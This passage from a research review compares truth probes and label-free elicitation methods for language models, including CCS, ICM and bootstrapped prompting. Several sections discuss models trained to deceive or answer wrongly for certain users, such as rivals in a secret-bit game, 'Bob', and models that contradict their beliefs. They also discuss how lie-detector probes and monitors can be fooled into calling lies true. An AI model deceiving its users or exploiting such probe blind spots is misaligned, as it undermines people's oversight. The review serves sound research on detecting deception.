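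This example can't explain everything Azizian and colleagues found. Averaging $w_A$ and $w_B$ would solve both tasks, but no combination of their six probes fully solved the seventh task. Still, the example shows that poor transfer and low cosine similarity don't prove that the model represents truth differently from task to task.

Later results fall between the two positions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together did well on every one, which the paper presents as evidence that general truth directions exist, though a sum of separate directions might also pass this test. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lying and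 the other types in base models than in chat models, so the angle between two truth directions also depends on the model's training.

Closely related tasks don't guarantee transfer either. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, changing the register left the truth direction largely intact. Switching to a different collection of questions disrupted it more than changing the register or the medical specialty did, even when both collections came from exams.

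All of this evidence against a shared direction comes from supervised probes. Leaving out the labels wouldn't make separate directions align, so there is no obvious reason for a label-free probe trained on biology to do better on mathematics. But contrast pairs may remove some of the obstacles to transfer. In plots by Azizian and colleagues, the activations cluster mainly by task and only secondarily by correctness. The subtraction in CCS cancels the topic along with everything else the two halves of a pair share, which may be one reason Burns and colleagues saw better transfer.

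Separate truth directions for different tasks could be an argument for label-free training. A supervised probe has to be trained on tasks with known answers, and its direction may not carry over to other tasks, while CCS can be trained directly on the questions nobody can answer. But CCS would still need an orientation, meaning which end of its direction corresponds to "true", and labels from a different task can't reliably provide one if the directions differ.

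### Negated statements

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative, like "The Earth orbits the Sun", or negated, like "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". Adding "not" barely changes what a statement is about, so a probe that detects truth should classify both kinds correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that supervised probes often fail on statements unlike those they were trained on. They trained small neural networks on the activations of LLaMA 30b, using labelled statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other topics, nearly all of them affirmative. They then tested the probes on affirmative and negated statements about scientific facts and companies. For the last column of the table, they also trained the probes on the affirmative statements about the tested topic and negated statements about the other test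 topic. The figures are accuracies in percent, and about half of the negated statements are true.

| Topic | Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Last | 83 | 41 | 53 |
| | Fourth from last | 82 | 37 | 57 |
| | Eighth from last | 81 | 37 | 60 |
| Companies | Last | 72 | 56 | 57 |
| | Fourth from last | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| | Eighth from last | 74 | 43 | 60 |

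Five of the six scores in the "Negated" column are below 50%. A probe that had lost the signal would score around 50%, so these probes were partly responding to something that negation reverses.

Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation. They approximate the activations for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, the order depends on the wording: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, and among negated statements the false ones do. The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. Schouten and Bloem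 found a feature like this among the three directions in their city statements.

If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the two directions can't be told apart. The probe learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$ instead, and the product of these two vectors is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

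The probe therefore scores above chance on negations if $t_G$ is longer, at chance if the two are equally long, and below chance if $t_P$ is longer. For example, if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles with lengths of 1 and 1.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, the probe would be 97% accurate on affirmative statements and 36% accurate on negated ones. This is not far from what Levinstein and Herrmann saw on facts.

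Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from labelled statements on six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topic, $t_G$ classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, while $t_P$ was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. $t_G$ also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which weren't in the training data. The same two-direction structure appeared in Llama, Gemma and LLaMA2 models. A detector based on this structure was 94% accurate on simple statements.

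Polarity doesn't explain every reversal. In Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues found that numerical comparisons differ only along $t_G$, so the failure to generalize from "larger than" to "smaller than" probably has another cause.

How well a probe transfers between tasks also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in the middle layers. A researcher who checked only affirmative facts would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

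### CCS on statements and their negations

The formula from Bürger and colleagues suggests that CCS should cope with polarity better than a supervised probe trained on affirmative statements. Take a contrast pair made of a statement and its negation. If the statement has truth value $\tau$, its negation has truth value $-\tau$ and polarity −1. After mean normalisation, the two halves are

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = -\tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P$$

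The difference between a statement and its negation is $2\tau\, t_G$, so the polarity-sensitive part cancels. The consistency loss also penalises a probe for using $t_P$, because that part has the same sign in both halves. Neither happens when both halves are affirmative, as in Vicidomini's "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Their difference is $2\tau(t_G + t_P)$, the same mixture a supervised probe learns from affirmative statements.

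When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on LLaMA 30b with statements and their negations, accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. At the fourth layer from the end, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for their negations. A probe that labels every affirmative statement true scores near 50%, because only about half of those statements are true.

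Levinstein and Herrmann applied mean normalisation, which was supposed to prevent this. A likely reason it failed is that their probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units. Subtracting each group's average gives the two groups the same average score on any linear probe, so a linear probe would need very lopsided data to separate them this cleanly. A neural network can also use differences in the groups' shape or spread, which subtraction leaves in place. Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy was just as low with other kinds of probe, but average accuracy doesn't show what a linear probe would have learned.

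Bürger and colleagues also found that CCS was less accurate than logistic regression on new topics, so in practice canceling $t_P$ doesn't make up for the lack of labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann add the conceptual argument that a probe might learn "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", since the probabilities that a claim has and lacks this property always add up to one. This doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. For an obscure fact, neither is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property would output 0 for both and be penalized. The argument works better for "commonly believed" alone, at least on questions where most people have an opinion.

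Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turn negation into a check on CCS. They pair a harmful claim, such as a stereotype, with a safe one that is often its negation, and follow each with "Yes" or "No". A consistent probe should give the safe claim with "Yes" about the same score as the harmful claim with "No". One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how often the probe accepts both claims or rejects both:

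$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No})$$

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has an index of 0.5. The median index was 0.41 among the larger models' layers where the probe separated safe from harmful claims with at least 75% accuracy, so even successful probes were often not very consistent. On the two main datasets, only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers reached that accuracy. The study provides little evidence about truth itself, because its labels are "safe" and "harmful", which a probe could separate by tone. But it shows that CCS often handles negated claims poorly on more recent models too.

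### Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

Label-free probes look better on Mallen and Belrose's "quirky" models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". The researchers made 96 of these models by training eight language models separately on each of the 12 tasks. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say 23 + 45 is 78.

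The hardest test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model is untruthful on hard ones. Mallen and Belrose measure how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

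The floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 from one trained to predict correct answers in Alice's contexts. The values are averages over models and tasks.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on differences | 54% | 36% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |

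CCS and PCA therefore had an AUROC of about 0.71 on hard questions that the models had learned to answer wrongly. More importantly, they rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers. Label-free probes that did well on Alice's easy questions also tended to do well on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes were less predictable, and in the later layers some tracked the model's output despite excellent scores on Alice's questions. So a researcher with labels for easy questions could estimate how far to trust a label-free probe elsewhere, which is much harder with a supervised one. However, the label-free probes often scored low even on Alice's easy questions.

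A difference in training data explains why this seems to contradict Farquhar and colleagues, whose probes readily learned a character's opinion. Their data included cases where the opinion and the truth disagreed, so the probe could learn the opinion separately from the truth. In the quirky models, the label-free probes were trained only on prompts where the character was right.

The last column of the table shows the results without that protection. When Mallen and Belrose trained on all questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap, even though they used correct labels to choose the orientation. Label-free methods are meant to be trained this way, on questions that nobody can label. Mallen and Belrose conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised, and that their advantage is that they tend to find features that don't depend on context. The larger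 training set added both Bob's name and harder questions, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

The good results also depended on uniform prompts. With a mixture of ten or more templates per task on Mistral 7B, the share recovered fell from 67% to about zero for CCS and from 59% to 6% for PCA, but only from 87% to 83% for logistic regression on the same pairs. When every prompt ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", the share rose to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA.

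Newer tests of lie detectors are less encouraging about whether probes can track truth when a model plays a character with false beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters, including conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes failed on these responses, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to give answers that contradict their beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes in that study did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Quirky models may be an unusually easy case, because their training ties each error to a single name and changes little else in the model.

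### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and isolates it in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A code given to the model assigns a letter to each bit value and changes on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

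On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. Training a probe to predict one is therefore exactly the same calculation as training it to predict the other. On rival trials they are always opposite, so for a probe trained only on allies,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that scores near 0 for truth scores near 1 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared supervised probes trained only on allies with probes trained on both roles, using each model's final layer. The table gives the probes' AUROC for the secret bit on new rival trials.

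| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

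The probe trained on both roles shows that the secret bit was still readable, so the 0.006 does not mean that Gemma had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. As Jayabahu notes, the problem has the same form as negation, with the role in place of polarity and the prescribed answer in place of the polarity-sensitive direction.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels, because the probes trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could be detecting a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to compare two quantities to work out the bit. On Gemma, the probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. But no model deceived rivals reliably in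 that version, so the near-zero scores have been shown only in the simpler game.

Testing a probe on more ally trials doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and compared a probe retrained for each prompt with one trained once and left unchanged. On one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged one had 0.986.

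Jayabahu's remedy is to train on labeled examples from both roles, so someone must already have identified the deceptive ones. Label-free training can include deception that no one has identified, but the probe may still learn the prescribed answer instead of the truth, because both can be contrast-consistent. Adding such data can even make CCS worse, as it did with the quirky models.

The choice of orientation could also hide the problem. Suppose a CCS probe learned the prescribed answer and had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. If the orientation were chosen using labels from those trials, as in the original CCS evaluations, the AUROC would become 0.994 and the probe would look like an almost perfect truth detector. Someone monitoring a deceptive model would have to choose the orientation from the ally trials alone, and the probe would then call nearly every lie true.

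## Whether other label-free methods and a few easy labels do better

CCS may fail because it uses no labels, or because it looks for the answer along a single direction in the activations. Label-free methods that let the language model answer in words help to separate these causes, as do probes trained with labels from an easier task. Both can beat CCS, but neither is reliable when the data contain a distractor, an uneven mix of answers, or questions without a right answer.

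### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of true/false labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. The labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning the same model, so the final answers come from the model's output rather than a probe.

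Let $D$ be the set of labelled examples, where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. To measure mutual predictability, ICM shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records the probability it gives to $y_i$. It adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)$$

A second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled true. The score is

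$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ starts at 50 and the researchers may lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is slow.

The paper illustrates this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

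| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $50\,P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless" and the second reverses every label. CCS has no good basis for choosing between them, but ICM can choose without being given any labels, because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean.

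The last row scores best even though it contradicts itself, since identical labels are easy to predict. The same thing happened in practice: maximising the score alone left many contradictions. The search therefore repairs them as it goes:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical relation to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
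3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks during the search.

A new label usually lowers the score, because it adds the logarithm of a probability, which is negative. If we ignore the new label's effect on the other labels, one with a probability of 0.9 has a 59% chance of being kept at $T = 10$, and one with a probability of 0.6 has an 8% chance. The search therefore tends to label easy examples first.

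ICM was far more accurate than CCS on all three main tasks, even though the CCS scores come from the best layer and orientation. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The labels in the last column are correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and individual human raters' opinions for Alpaca. When the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

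ICM's mistakes seem to follow the model's judgement. ICM's labels worked better in prompt examples than labels with the same number of random mistakes. Starting the search with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the model's understanding of the task could compensate for wrong starting labels.

The paper also reports failures. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing connected the sun with quality. Without its consistency checks, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. The researchers also trained two chat assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, one with ICM's labels and one with human labels. The ICM version scored lower on mathematics and code, though higher on chat and safety.

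### How much of the gap is the probe's fault

On TruthfulQA, ICM beat CCS by 28 percentage points, so Llama 3.1 70B must be able to distinguish true answers from false ones far better than CCS did. But a better probe might not have matched ICM using the same activations. CCS reads the activations for one question at a time, while ICM either puts many labelled examples before the question or changes the model's weights, both of which alter the activations. A closer comparison would train CCS on prompts that contain the same examples.

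In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues built a label-free probe whose objective imitates mutual predictability, and on a few datasets it was about as accurate as CCS. They explain that a linear probe can easily predict labels from one another when a wide gap separates the two groups, and that the confidence loss in CCS also rewards a wide gap. The similar accuracy suggests that ICM's advantage comes more from how it uses the model than from its objective. The evidence is limited, though, because both probes were often close to the supervised ceiling, which left little room for a difference.

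The TruthfulQA score is also flawed because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency check for that dataset used the correct labels. The check required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The check forces these answers to share a label, so a model that can rule out London also gets the others right. This leak probably doesn't explain most of the 28 points, since accuracy fell only moderately when the ICM team removed the check on this dataset.

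Reproducing ICM has been difficult too. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They had confirmed the settings with the ICM team, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require correct labels to locate the peak. However, a member of the original team had replicated the findings on another model with separate code.

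### Bootstrapped prompting

ICM takes a lot of compute. To check each new label, it runs the model on every example labelled so far, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end GPUs.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a cheaper method, bootstrapped few-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, and bootstrapping takes their answers from the model itself:

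1. Ask the model about a random set of examples with no solved examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these examples, four that the model called true and four it called false, into prompts for a new set.
3. Use the new answers as examples in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples each.

This took about 40 minutes for 1,000 examples. A variant that also removes contradictions after each round closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

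Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and 16 examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did nearly as well as correct labels. Even when the labels are wrong, the examples show the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. Much of ICM's improvement over the model's plain answers on these datasets is therefore easy to get. CCS had no such examples in its prompts.

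The prompts in the ICM experiments also ended with a stray space. Llama models usually predict a number after a space like this, which made "True" and "False" less likely. Removing the space improved the model's accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones.

Label-free training stopped keeping up with fine-tuning on correct labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the model learns new skills from large training runs on correct labels, and that it can't learn them from its own labels.

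### Prompting on data with distractors

ICM's score does not single out truth. If every label follows a professor's opinion, a model that notices the pattern can predict each label from the others. The labels are also consistent, because the professor agrees with only one of two different answers. The prompt's request for truth favours correct labels, but only if the model follows that request instead of a more prominent pattern.

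Bootstrapping could make matters worse. If the first answers agree with the professor's opinion more often than chance, so will the examples in the next prompt, and the model may learn to copy the pattern.

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting, but not ICM, on their datasets with distractors. Like CCS, bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning on the political statements. But on the news comments, it was the only method without correct labels that favoured sexual explicitness over toxicity when the prompt asked for sexual explicitness.

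On the mixture of mathematics and political values that Canavan and colleagues used, the CCS probe mistakenly sorted items by subject. Replacing the probe with prompts led to a different mistake, endorsing every liberal claim.

### Many weak probes in place of one

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for improving probes. The first is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of many probes in case the most prominent feature isn't truth but another one is. They combined 128 or 256 probes at a time, using either random probes or the first principal components of the differences, and weighted them in two ways.

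Consensus weighting needs no labels. It adds the probes one by one and, to keep them from cancelling one another out, reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples.

A rough calculation suggests that this favours the most prominent feature again. Let $w$ be the direction of the ensemble, $r$ a new random probe and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much they vary in each direction. If the differences are normally distributed with mean zero, the two agree on more than half of the examples exactly when

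$$r \cdot \Sigma w > 0$$

After any reversal, $r$ points to the same side as $\Sigma w$, and its components in other directions average out over many probes. Each new probe therefore tends to pull the ensemble towards $\Sigma w$. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ stretches a vector most along the direction of greatest variance, and repeating it is a standard way to compute the first principal component. With enough random probes, the consensus should drift towards that component, which PCA finds directly.

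The other scheme weights each probe by its AUROC on an easy labelled task:

$$\text{weight} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would be equally useful if its predictions were reversed, but this formula gives it almost no weight, so the scheme does not use some of the information in the easy labels.

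### Easy labels, alone and with CCS

Easy-to-hard training fits an ordinary supervised probe to an easy task, statements that one number is larger than another, and then applies the probe to the hard task. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other simple datasets, but early tests on mathematics with distractors gave similar results.

Their second hope combines these labels with CCS. The probe minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

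$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard, unlabelled}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy, labelled})$$

The CCS loss is meant to find features that matter in the hard data, and the easy labels are meant to rule out the wrong ones. In the earlier two-feature model, CCS can settle on either the truth direction $u$ or the distractor direction $v$. The easy labels help if the truth direction for number comparisons overlaps with $u$ more than with $v$. If that direction is at right angles to both, the labels don't affect which one the probe learns.

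Neither approach worked consistently on the data with distractors. The ensembles of principal components that didn't follow political leaning still followed toxicity on the news comments. Giving all the probes in an ensemble equal variance, to keep the most prominent directions from dominating, lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems that included the professor's opinion.

Probes trained only on number comparisons also followed political leaning. Their training data contained no political statements, so a label-free search can't explain this. Llama 3.1 8B may represent the accuracy of political statements in a way that depends on their leaning, or the direction for number comparisons may happen to overlap with political leaning. In either case, using labels from an easy task didn't remove the distractor.

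Easy labels had their clearest success on the shell commands. The table shows the AUROC when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe:

| Model | Easy labels alone | Every other method without correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | at most 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | at most 0.75 |

A probe trained only on easy labels never sees the shell commands during training, so the shortage of malicious examples can't harm it. Adding the CCS loss exposed the probe to that shortage. On the 70B model, both this combination and the ensembles weighted by the easy task did worse than the easy labels alone.

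Surprisingly, a direction learned from comparing numbers can identify malicious commands. The shortcut in this dataset, commands written by a weaker model, alone gives an AUROC of 0.79, so the probe must have used something else, at least in part. The success also depended on the model. On the 8B version, CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data, compared with 0.67 from easy labels. Two models are too few to tell whether size was the reason, and a researcher without labels for the hard task would not know which result to expect.

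Neither the other label-free methods nor the easy labels worked well on questions without a right answer, and relative confidence on the mixture of mathematics and politics stayed low. This is unsurprising for the easy labels, since every comparison between two numbers is either true or false, so the probe sees no examples of questions it should leave open. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

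### Long answers

Long answers are hard to judge without labels, even for methods that don't use probes, and many of the questions that people can't check have long answers. *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested nine label-free measures of uncertainty on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some use the probabilities of the words in an answer. Others, such as semantic entropy, generate several answers and measure how much their meanings differ.

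They scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under the resulting curve with that of random discarding and of a perfect ordering:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{measure}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The table gives averages over three datasets with short answers (about two words) and three with long ones (about 21 to 54 words). The supervised probe is SAPLMA on the middle layer.

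| Method | Llama, short | Gemma, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Best of the nine label-free measures | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Supervised probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Supervised probe, trained on other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

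On short answers, the probability of the whole answer beat the probe trained on other datasets, so label-free methods aren't always worse. On long answers, every label-free measure was close to random.

The first measure does poorly partly because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which lowers the scores of long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.12 and one of 55 tokens scores 0.003, whether or not the answers are correct. Perplexity adjusts for length but hardly did better. A long answer can also mix true and false statements, and because the model can phrase it in many ways, a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than uncertainty about the facts.

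The near-zero scores may exaggerate the failure. Stacey and colleagues judged quality with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference text, and found correctness much harder to measure on long answers than on short ones. When they used GPT-5 as the judge for both training and testing on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the supervised probe on Llama scored 0.69. It still scored 0.31 after training on a mixture of other datasets. In addition, two of the three long-answer datasets are summarisation tasks, so the comparison between short and long answers is partly between question answering and summarising.
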